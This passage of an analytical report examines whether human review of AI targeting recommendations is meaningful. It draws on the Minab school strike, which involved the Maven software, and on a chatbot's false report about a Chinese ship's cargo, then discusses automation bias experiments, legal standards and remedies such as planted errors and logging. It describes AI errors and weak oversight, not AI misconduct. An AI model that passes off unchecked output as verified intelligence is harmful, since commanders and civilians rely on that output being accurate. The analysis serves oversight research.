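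The general submitted findings to Centcom in April. The official said the report had been delayed since then because the failures, which went back years and involved several layers of the organisation, needed further examination. Hegseth had promised in March to share the truth once the Pentagon had it. President Trump, who initially blamed Iran, said in July that he doubted there could be a conclusive report. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections on 3 November at the earliest. It had not been published as of mid-October 2026.

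Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that it found an accumulation of smaller failures rather than a single catastrophic decision. These were old intelligence, hurried planning, cuts in civilian protection and too much reliance on AI. Without the report, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Officials might emphasise the database or the software to protect the commanders, or the staff cuts because they are angry about them.

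Secrecy may also have stopped other reviewers from learning from the mistake. Centcom allowed only a handful of officers to see the interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to Cohen's sources, while commanders who could have used the information were still striking Iran.

### What AI contributed at Minab

No public evidence shows that AI identified the school as a military target. People had classified the building as part of the base long before the war. According to Just Security, officials thought it unlikely that an AI-assisted mapping system had caused the error.

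But Maven was part of the process that led to the strike. People involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that staff entered the site, still under its old classification, into Maven along with other potential targets, and that it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. They did not explain what the recommendation was based on, or how much of it came from the software and how much from the staff. The simplest explanation is that Maven helped to rank a site that people had already misclassified.

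Just Security raises the concern that software may have "laundered" the old error by giving it a false look of analytical confidence. This could happen if a reviewer took a high priority on the screen as new evidence that the building was military, when it would have meant only that a naval facility at this location was worth hitting early. To know whether anyone made this mistake, investigators would need to see what Maven displayed and ask the reviewers how they understood it.

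The evidence of an error of omission is more direct. The officials said that some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but could not explain why. When the software flagged nothing, these staff may have assumed that the file was sound. Skitka's students made a similar mistake in the flight simulator when they missed events that the automated aid had not flagged.

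Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users' understanding of what such tools do often comes to differ from what the contract provides. After the strike, Palantir built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

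If Maven had no date-checking function before the strike, the staff relied on a check that did not exist. Whether that was automation bias depends on why they didn't check the dates themselves. An officer who had been wrongly told in training that Maven checks dates was misinformed, and would probably start checking them once corrected. An officer showed automation bias if he knew that Maven didn't check dates but stopped checking them himself because the system usually seemed right.

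The officials' account is also hard to reconcile with CNN's. The databases reportedly contained warnings about old intelligence, while staff were waiting for Maven to alert them to it. Perhaps the warnings did not carry over into Maven, or Maven displayed them and people clicked past them. Or perhaps the staff who trusted the software were not the commanders who bypassed the warnings. Better display would help if Maven had failed to show the warnings, but it would do little if a commander saw them and went ahead.

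### Negligence, recklessness and intent

Just Security finds two probable violations of the law. A strike directed at a building that is in fact civilian violates the rule of distinction on its face, although the United States asks whether the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. Failing to verify the target is a separate violation. The article argues that the checking is hard to call adequate because the building was fixed, the data were years old and ordinary satellite images showed the change.

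The article concludes that probably no one committed a war crime. The Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, requires intent and knowledge, and the United States is not a party to it. A commander might also be responsible for ignoring information that clearly indicated a crime, but the article found no evidence of a specific warning about the building. It describes dereliction of duty under American military law as a more realistic charge, because a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. But the charge applies only to uniformed personnel, and the prosecutor would have to attribute the failure to a particular person, which would be hard because many people left the mistake uncorrected for years.

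The report that commanders bypassed warnings makes the case against them stronger than the article assumed, but it does not show that they knew about the school. Knowingly taking an unjustified risk is recklessness, which is worse than negligence but less than intending the result. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reported. The investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike amounted to a war crime, but "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. The Pentagon's unpublished interviews could strengthen or weaken the conclusion.

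### The false report on a Chinese ship

The software introduced the error about the Chinese ship, whereas the error at Minab predated the software. In September, CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an intelligence report had circulated in the American military that spring. According to that report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Other outlets' accounts rely on CNN's, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

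According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent the report out.

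It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The difference may be small, since a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* described the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones.

The new format probably made the claim more persuasive, though no better supported. People who receive a standard intelligence report usually assume that an analyst has already weighed the sources, whereas they can see that an answer labelled as a chatbot's still needs checking. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report looked like any other and commanders treated it as accurate.

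Armed personnel were getting ready to intercept and board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the interception. One source called the report "entirely false" and told CNN that it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

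No one has explained what prompted the late check. If the rules required someone to go back to the sources before a boarding, the procedure worked, though late, but if one officer happened to find the claim strange, the outcome depended on who was on duty. According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, it is also unknown which checks the report went through before it circulated and whether the analyst knew of the chatbot's mistake.

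### Who relied on the machine

Of the people involved in the two incidents, the analyst is the most likely to have shown automation bias. If the manifest listed ordinary goods and the analyst accepted the chatbot's reading without checking it against the manifest, that was a clear error of commission. But the manifest may have listed a technical part that only a specialist could identify. In that case, the analyst could not easily have checked the chatbot's answer, but could still have asked a specialist before sending out the report.

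Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*. Some officials also said the tools put analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster. These are insiders' impressions rather than measurements, but the one about younger analysts fits experiments in which less experienced radiologists were more easily misled.

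The commanders who prepared the boarding made a different mistake. As far as is publicly known, they did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, so they could hardly have trusted the identification too much because it came from a machine. They trusted a colleague's report because it looked like the colleague's own work, and a commander who was very sceptical of AI might have done the same.

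Commanders at Minab who bypassed the warnings put speed first despite having information that weighed against relying on the files, so they weren't deferring to a machine either. Training them to distrust software would not have fixed this, and might have made them take automated warnings less seriously.

### Why officials caught one mistake and missed the other

Haste played a part in both cases, but the Americans had more opportunity to recheck their assessment of the ship. A cargo ship is slow and a navy can follow it, so they could delay the boarding without necessarily losing the chance. The school building could not move, but commanders had to approve it as a target in a very large attack scheduled for a set date.

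The ship was also a single, unusual case. Boarding it could have led to a clash with China, so everyone involved had a strong reason to ask how good the evidence was. The school was one of more than 1,000 entries, and its file described an ordinary naval facility. If this difference explains the outcomes, reviewers give most attention to targets that are dangerous for their own side, and an ordinary-looking file can pass with little scrutiny however many civilians are in the building. This is a guess from two cases, but officers are unlikely to worry equally about every entry on a long list.

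A more accurate chatbot would probably have prevented the false report on the ship. At Minab, it could have made a difference only if somebody had also given it the analyst's remarks or a good image and asked it to look for contradictions. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to make similar checks, such as comparing target lists with public maps. Such a program might well have found the school, but commanders would still have had to act on this additional warning.

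American forces have made mistakes like the one at Minab without AI, as in the Belgrade embassy bombing, when they reportedly used an outdated map. Minab is therefore strong evidence that a target file can lack the decisive facts and still pass several human checks, but much weaker evidence that AI caused those checks to fail. Without the investigation's report, the claim that staff relied too much on Maven rests on what a few officials told journalists.

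Human review of AI output is not always nominal: in the case of the Chinese ship, people looked at the evidence and stopped the operation. That case does not show how often review would succeed. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive, and errors that nobody notices are not counted. A source familiar with current military policy told CNN that the use of AI in targeting was growing while there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops.

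## How to tell nominal review from meaningful review

If all four premises hold for a unit, its human review is nominal. Similarly, witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that a human's approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An approval looks the same in a log whether or not the reviewer read the sources, so we need a test that goes beyond the approval.

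The purpose of review is to stop wrong recommendations, so it should be judged by how many it would stop. Suppose the software has labelled a tax clerk as a fighter. Would this reviewer, working under this procedure, probably have stopped the strike? Review is meaningful if reviewers would stop a good share of the mistakes the software is likely to make. It is nominal if they would fail to stop nearly all of them, even if everybody followed the rules.

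There is no natural line between nominal and meaningful review, and the same review can be meaningful for some types of error and nominal for others. The voice check that an Israeli officer described could catch a woman mistakenly listed as a suspected fighter, but not a male nurse. On this definition, a reviewer who approves every file may still be reviewing meaningfully if every file was right and the reviewer would have noticed a wrong one.

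### Five conditions

A reviewer is unlikely to stop many wrong recommendations unless five conditions hold:

1. **Independent information.** The reviewer can reach evidence that the software neither wrote nor selected, such as a new image or the original report.
2. **Time.** There is enough of it to use that evidence, including any wait for it to arrive.
3. **Competence.** The reviewer knows what would make the target unlawful, what the score means and how the system tends to fail.
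4. **Authority to refuse.** A refusal stops the strike, or at least sends the file to somebody who has to look at the evidence.
5. **No penalty for refusing.** The reviewer doesn't expect to suffer for a refusal made in good faith.

The authority to reject a file is easy to confuse with the freedom to do so without penalty. An officer may have a formal right to reject any file and still know that people who use that right don't get promoted. Superiors can also discourage refusals without threatening anybody. Amoroso and colleagues describe an "authority bias", through which junior staff copy their senior colleagues' lenient attitude to the software.

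Different people can meet different conditions for meaningful review, as long as the information reaches someone with the authority to act on it. Before the strike on the school in Minab, an analyst had noticed that the building had changed, and commanders could have taken it off the target list, but his remarks never reached them.

A reviewer may approve files out of habit even when all five conditions hold. The conditions let reviewers catch errors, but someone has to measure how many they catch.

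### Hard cases

An officer might spend two hours on a summary that a language model has written from 40 intelligence reports. She knows the law, is free to refuse and reads every sentence twice, but she can't open the reports. She may notice a contradiction or an impossible date, but not that an informant's "may have stored equipment" has become "stores weapons", or that the model left out a report of children in the yard. Her review is nominal for errors of this kind, even though she is careful.

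A reviewer may not sense that any information is missing. Amoroso and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's phrase "what you see is all there is", which describes how people tend to build the best story they can from the information in front of them and ignore what is absent.

Access to the source reports would help a reviewer even if she had no time to read them all. Suppose a model's 20-sentence summary of the reports on a building has one incorrect sentence. If she checks four sentences at random against the reports, she has a 20% chance of including the incorrect one. If only four sentences bear on whether the building is a lawful target, and she checks those, she will find any mistake in them that the reports reveal. She would still miss any relevant fact that the model left out.

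A short approval time does not by itself prove that a review is nominal. For example, software might mark an object as an enemy tank while live video shows a tank firing in an empty field. A reviewer who recognises the model and knows that no friendly tanks are near could approve the target in five seconds. The video is independent of the software's label, and five seconds is enough to notice if the object were a bus. The review is meaningful for that mistake, though it might not expose a decoy.

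A refusal can also have no effect. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of rejecting a certain wrong target, but a commander who gets a refusal may ask a second reviewer and then a third, and needs only one approval. The target is stopped only if all three refuse, and the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If any one of the three could veto the strike, the chance of stopping it would be about 94%. Both figures assume that the reviewers judge independently, which is unlikely if they all see the same screen. Still, the same people could provide weak or strong review, depending on what happens after a refusal.

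### What records can prove

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers reject 20. The override rate is 2%.

| How the 20 rejections fell | Wrong recommendations stopped | Right recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on wrong recommendations | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| At random | 2 on average | 18 on average | 98 on average |
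| All on right recommendations | 0 | 20 | 100 |

The reviewers caught at most 20% of the errors, and about 2% if they rejected files at random. The override rate therefore gives only an upper limit on the share of errors caught.

The maximum share of errors that reviewers could have caught also depends on how many errors there were. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, 20 rejections could have included all of them. A 2% override rate is damning if the software is wrong 10% of the time, but it could be healthy if the software is wrong 1% of the time. Critics who quote a low override rate therefore need to know the software's precision. A spokesman who quotes a high rate needs to know it too, because reviewers who reject 30% of files at random will still approve about 70% of the errors.

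Staff can measure detection directly by planting files they know to be wrong among the real ones and counting how many of those the reviewers reject. If reviewers catch 10 of 50 planted files, the estimated detection rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33%. If they catch 40 of 200, the estimate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 15 to 26%.

Reviewers who rejected 2% of files at random would catch about one of 50 planted errors, so catching 10 of them is good evidence that the reviewers were responding to something in the files. Staff would also have to count how many correct files the reviewers rejected, since a reviewer who rejects every file catches every planted error.

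A test with planted errors measures only how well reviewers catch errors like those. A file with a hospital's coordinates is much easier to reject than one in which a clerk's calls resemble a fighter's. Staff also can't plant a kind of error that nobody in the force has recognised yet, such as a rule that wrongly treats all clerks as fighters.

Other records are better at exposing nominal review than at proving meaningful review. If a log shows that the reviewer approved a target four seconds after opening the file, without opening the source reports, the reviewer did not read those reports on that occasion. But a log showing that the file was open for half an hour does not prove that the reviewer studied it, because they may have been doing something else.

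Somebody also has to keep such records after a system enters service. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so the answers may improve. But without monitoring, the Pentagon won't know how often a system errs in use, so it can't interpret the system's override rate.

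### American standards

Official standards mostly specify that people must have a role, and leave open what their review should be able to stop.

The main American standard is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, last issued in 2023. It requires designs that "allow" the people in charge of a weapon to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The word "appropriate" lets the level vary, which is sensible because a crew facing an incoming missile has less time to review it than staff have to review a building. But unless somebody specifies the level for each use, it is hard to show that a unit has fallen short.

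The directive's word "allow" is also weak, because a screen with a "reject" button allows judgment even if the operator never has time to use it. The directive is about weapons, so it offers little guidance on software that only proposes targets and by definition leaves the decision to a person.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The Pentagon had not released the update by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*.

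The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg's report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a new chapter on future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current systems, according to the doctrine, a human initiates actions.

If the action is a strike, a monitor who has doubts must intervene to stop it, whereas a reviewer whose approval is required can delay it by waiting for a better image. "Actions" might also mean something milder, such as redirecting a drone's camera, and the Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*.

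### International standards

Many campaigners and scholars prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which they developed mainly for autonomous weapons. Amoroso and colleagues extend it to decision support. They say the human must serve as a fail-safe who can counteract the machine's failures, and approval must not shrink to "clerical rubber-stamping". This is close to defining review by what it can change. Amoroso and colleagues think existing international law can already be read as requiring such control, but they want states to write it into a treaty or their own military manuals.

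A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible treaty on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A November 2024 draft, described in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, would have prohibited using systems that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

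The group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. IANS, relaying The Washington Post, reported that American and Russian diplomats had forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack. References to explainability and traceability were also removed. The text still describes human control and judgement as necessary to comply with international law.

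Governments already disagree about what that commits them to. Türkiye stated that the references to control and judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia wants each state to decide on the forms and methods of control, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under Russia's approach, a state could choose the 20-second check as its form of human control.

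The scope of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December draft, leaves another gap. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The definition excludes software whose proposals need a human's approval, however quickly the human gives it. ICRC (2026) urged governments in August not to narrow the definition, which it called the foundation for the other provisions.

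The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions require consensus, so a few objections were enough to block the mandate. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported.

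The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative that other states have endorsed, covers military AI in general, including decision support. It calls for training the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. This training addresses competence, but the declaration is not legally binding.

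The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk civilian systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

The company that supplies the system has to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system and decides on staffing and workload. Enforcement is also difficult, because proving that someone deferred too much to the system usually requires knowing what the right decision was, and for many decisions nobody can establish that. Planted errors avoid this problem because whoever plants them knows the right answer beforehand.

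| Standard | What it covers | What it requires | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons | Design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Pentagon policy |
| UN experts' text of September 2026 | Lethal autonomous weapons | Human control and judgement | Not binding |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | Military AI, including decision support | Training, partly to reduce automation bias | Not binding |
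| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk civilian systems | Human oversight, with awareness of automation bias | Binding law |

None of these standards sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The same minimum would make little sense for both missile defence and a strike on a house, but a force could set a separate minimum for each use and test its reviewers against it.

### Who is responsible for a nominal approval

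A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not the reviewer was careful. Individual responsibility is harder to assign. For example, an analyst might approve a strike on a tax clerk after checking only that the voice on the phone is male.

If the analyst could have opened the intercepts and had time to do so, he bears part of the responsibility. If he was ordered to check only the voice, the commander who gave the order bears most of it. If that commander had relied on a test report that put the software's precision at 99% when the testers had measured 90%, whoever changed the figure is responsible too. In each case we can ask who could have prevented the mistake and what they knew.

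The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the UN experts that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. This seems right about the analyst who could check only a voice, but it is too sweeping for the people above him. A commander who decides that a voice check is enough has a great deal of control over what happens next, and can be held responsible for that decision even if he never sees the clerk's file.

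Criminal liability is narrower because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. Amoroso and colleagues argue that reported Israeli practice could meet that standard. In their view, a force that uses a system it knows is wrong in about 10% of cases accepts the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it is not allowed to attack. They conclude that the state is responsible for this, and that the individuals involved are too if the conduct amounts to a war crime.

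This argument depends on accounts that the Israeli military disputes, and it may apply to too many commanders. If an army without AI carries out 5,000 strikes and misidentifies the target in 2% of them, its commanders can also be virtually certain that some strikes will hit the wrong people, but few lawyers would call the whole campaign criminal for that reason. The case against a commander is much stronger if he knew about the errors, could have removed many of them with a feasible check, and told his staff to skip it.

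Proving that a review was nominal would require records that such a review may never produce. If the only entry is the analyst's approval, investigators can identify him from it, but not who set the rule he followed. The analyst may then be the easiest person to blame, even though he had the least control.

### Accountability without control

A defender of weak review might argue that a signature is better than none. It gives investigators a name and a time to start from. It may also make reviewers more careful, since automation bias seems to vary with how accountable users are. And an officer who has to approve each strike can refuse an outrageous one, even if he misses subtler mistakes.

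These are good reasons to keep the signature, but accountability improves a decision only if the person can do something differently. An analyst who fears punishment for a wrong approval but has no access to the sources can only guess or refuse everything. Weak review is also harmful if others rely on it. A commander may accept a less reliable system, or a lawyer may skip a check, because a human has supposedly examined every file. If reviewers catch 2% of the errors, those colleagues should plan for almost all the errors to get past review.

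### If the machine is better than the reviewer

The opposite objection is that a sufficiently accurate machine needs no reviewer. In the flight-simulator experiment, students with an automated aid did hardly better than the aid would have done alone. A reviewer can also make the results worse. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who catches two of the 10 and rejects 2% of the 990 correct ones prevents two wrong strikes and loses about 20 real targets.

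The same error rates can justify dropping the review in one case and keeping it in another. If the targets are missiles heading for a city, removing that reviewer could save lives. If they are men in their homes, the force can look again tomorrow at the 20 it rejected, so a day's delay may be worth accepting to spare two households.

The objection also assumes that the machine is better at the whole task. Software may identify members of an armed group more accurately than any analyst but have no information about who is in a target's house tonight. Its accuracy may also fall as the war goes on, and somebody has to notice. That person need not approve every file and might do more good by investigating a random sample each week.

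A force that finds its reviewers add nothing could be honest about it and remove them. It would then have to defend letting software choose whom to attack, despite its error rates and without citing a human's approval. If it keeps them as nominal reviewers, the software still chooses the targets in practice, but the force can avoid making that defence.

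## Measures meant to make review effective

A force can try to make human review effective by changing what reviewers see on the screen, how the organisation uses them, or what the software does. These measures address different premises of the argument, so one that reduces reviewers' deference to the software may not help if they lack a relevant fact or have only three minutes to decide.

### Explaining the output

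If software showed the reasons for its answer, a reviewer could in theory tell good reasons from bad ones and defer less. Early experiments seemed to support this, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the software in them was far better at the task than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it improved their results. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the software's help, which was still less than the software's 87.0% on its own.

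Bansal and colleagues tested software that was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 online participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the software 84%. People who saw the software's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Accuracy was 88% when the software also highlighted the words behind its answer, which was not a significant difference.

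For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the software's preferred answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, the explanation helped even when the answer was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes themselves and learned to rely less on the software.

Explanations seem most likely to increase misplaced trust when they give evidence only for the recommended answer and the reader could not easily spot the mistake without them. Both conditions hold for a score based on a man's contacts. In a pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both answers weakened this effect, but in the main experiment it did not make people significantly more accurate.

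Romeo and Conti's 2025 review also found that explanations can make a system more acceptable without improving decisions. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found the opposite, as its title indicates. For target review, the important question is whether any such gain came from people catching more wrong answers or only from following more right ones.

Long explanations also take time to read. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) describes a panel at which the researcher Jurriaan van Diggelen warned that users may not have time to consider all the information a system provides. He suggested brief explanations and a list of pros and cons for each possible action.

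### Showing sources and dates

Linking each claim in a target's profile to the original report can give the reviewer facts that the profile leaves out. The reviewer could see, for example, that an informant said a building "may have stored equipment", and when he said it. The date shown must be that of the observation, because an analyst may have edited the database entry last week even though nobody has looked at the building for ten years.

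Giving reviewers access to the intelligence sources behind a target is fairly easy if the intelligence is already digital, but reviewers need clearance to open the sources and time to read them. I know of no experiment that has tested this measure on target files. The main argument for it is that even a careful reviewer can't catch some errors without the sources.

### Judging before seeing the advice

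*Confirmation bias* (2025) lists proposed remedies meant to change how people think about advice, including arguments for alternative answers, estimates of uncertainty and a delay before the machine's answer appears. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think first.

In the experiment, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Simulated software identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a warning that the suggestion was uncertain. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table groups these last three designs as "forced reflection" and shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

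| | No software | Immediate explanation | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the software was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the software when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection more than tripled the rate of right answers when the software was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had no software. Judging from the averages, when the software was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate explanation and 67% with forced reflection. That loss offset most of the gain forced reflection produced when the software was wrong. Whether forced reflection is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error would be for the target in question.

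The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first is better than waiting. Participants who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse, which is a reason not to choose a targeting screen based on users' preferences.

Better evidence for judging first comes from Swaroop and colleagues' countdown experiment, in which it limited the extra reliance on bad advice.

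A man's presence in the queue already shows the reviewer that software has flagged him, so hiding his score would hide only part of the software's advice. The force could mix in files on people the software had not flagged and reveal the scores only after the reviewer had decided. Adding an equal number of these files would double the work, and the force would have to make sure that nobody could approve a strike on those people by mistake.

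### Prompts for a second look

A prompt might ask the reviewer to name one fact that counts against the target, or to confirm when somebody last saw the building. This could interrupt habitual approval, but people also get used to prompts. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

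Reviewers will probably come to dismiss a prompt out of habit if doing so takes only one click. A prompt that requires a new image before the "approve" button works is harder to ignore, but it takes longer and will sometimes delay a lawful strike.

### Training and planted errors

Training is meant to reduce deference by giving reviewers a more accurate idea of what the software can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes this among possible remedies. A useful course would show reviewers old files with known outcomes so they learn which mistakes the software often makes, such as identifying clerks as fighters. Teaching students about automation errors reduced errors of commission in Skitka's simulator, and training may also be why West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians.

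Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users and regular reviews of an organisation's policies as the technology changes. A single course may not be enough, because a system can change after its users are trained. In December 2023, for example, Tesla recalled two million cars to add controls and alerts through a software update, but it provided no training and drivers could skip the written summary. Four months later the regulator opened an investigation that covered the update. A targeting system may also change several times during a war, which will leave reviewers with outdated knowledge of its weaknesses.

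Planting errors can help measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, and may also keep reviewers alert. If 10 of 1,000 real files are wrong, a reviewer sees a mistake in one of every 100 files on average. Adding 40 files with planted errors raises that to about one in every 21. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage.

The planted files would add only about 4% to reviewing time. The greater danger is that one of them could lead to a strike, so the force would need a separate safeguard to prevent the strike even if every reviewer approved the file. Reviewers could also learn to look only for the kinds of mistakes that staff tend to plant.

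Immediate feedback on these files might also help. It seemed to in Shaw and Nave's experiment, although they also paid participants for right answers.

### A second reviewer who argues against the target

A second reviewer could be assigned to find reasons not to strike, which armies call red teaming. This gives somebody permission to object, which may help if junior officers are reluctant to contradict their superiors. It also requires another skilled person's time on each file, so a force might reserve the role for homes and other places where civilians are likely to be present.

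A second reviewer who sees the same profile as the first is not independent. Suppose 100 target files are wrong, and the profile contains a clue to the mistake in 50 of them. A reviewer who notices 80% of the clues stops 40 wrong strikes. A second, equally good reviewer working separately raises the total to only 48, because neither can find the 50 errors that the profile doesn't reveal. If the second reviewer instead ignored the profile and examined fresh images that exposed 30 of those 50 errors, the total would be 70.

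Kahn and colleagues give a civilian example of the same evidence misleading many people. Faulty accounting software at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 local postmasters. Users accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them, even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a "live red team" that continuously tests recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. It would be much faster than a human red team and could search more reports for contrary evidence than a person could read. But if the red-team AI uses the same database as the system it checks and a similar model, it may repeat that system's mistakes. Reviewers may also take a lack of objections as evidence that the target is sound. The commentary acknowledges that questioning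 a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves.

### Limits on targets per reviewer

A limit on files per shift addresses the fourth premise, at least when the problem is a backlog of files. If a basic check takes 17 minutes, a reviewer can do at most 28 in eight hours without a break. To check each of 1,000 proposals a day once, a force would need about 36 reviewers' shifts, and to check each three times it would need more than 100. The force could also choose to examine fewer proposals.

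The War on the Rocks commentary calculates that 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision. This is true only if one person makes all the decisions one after another. Before a war, commanders can plan to have more reviewers.

A limit on the number of target files would help little when the target is a launcher about to fire. It could also turn into a quota if superiors start to expect 28 approvals from every shift. The experiments on time pressure offer only mixed, indirect support for limits, and none tested a limit on target files.

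### Mandatory vetting of old intelligence

Software can easily block a file when the last observation of the target is older than a set limit, so that a person has to look at the target again before the strike can go ahead. This check could have exposed the change at the Minab school, where an analyst's note about the building never reached the staff who chose it as a target.

The rule would have to require a new observation, not just another check of the same database. Commanders in the Iran campaign reportedly bypassed general warnings about old intelligence, so the rule would also have to bind commanders, or at least require a named senior officer to justify any exception in writing.

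A force could avoid overloading the intelligence agencies by having its own analysts check fixed buildings against recent images and send the agencies only doubtful cases. The limit on how old target information can be should vary by target, because a runway's use rarely changes, whereas a man can leave a house in minutes.

### Labels and logs of AI use

A label on an intelligence report could show which parts a chatbot wrote and whether anybody checked them against the sources. As far as is publicly known, the commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship had no such label. One would have given them a reason to check the claim about the cargo earlier. The label has to stay with the text when somebody copies it into another document.

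A log records more detail for later use, such as the model's version, the question, the answer, the reports the model used and what the reviewer opened. The War on the Rocks commentary cites the review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. Investigators could not do the same for a target proposed by AI if nobody had kept the inputs and outputs.

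Logs cost little compared with a strike, but they contain secrets and somebody has to read them. They may prevent later mistakes, though not the first, if the force uses them to find out which errors recur.

### Testing, stricter thresholds and easier tasks

Testing software where the force intends to use it addresses errors before any reviewer sees them, and is arguably part of the legal duty to verify. The force could run the software without acting on its output, choose at random 300 of the people it flagged, and investigate them with evidence the software had not used. If each investigation took four hours, 30 analysts could finish in a 40-hour week. They would have to repeat the test when the fighting changed people's behaviour.

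On the panel Woodcock describes, the engineer Gregor Pavlin said developers were trying to make systems flag situations in which they may be less reliable. Such warnings would help, but they cannot replace a test, because they may also fail in situations the developers did not expect.

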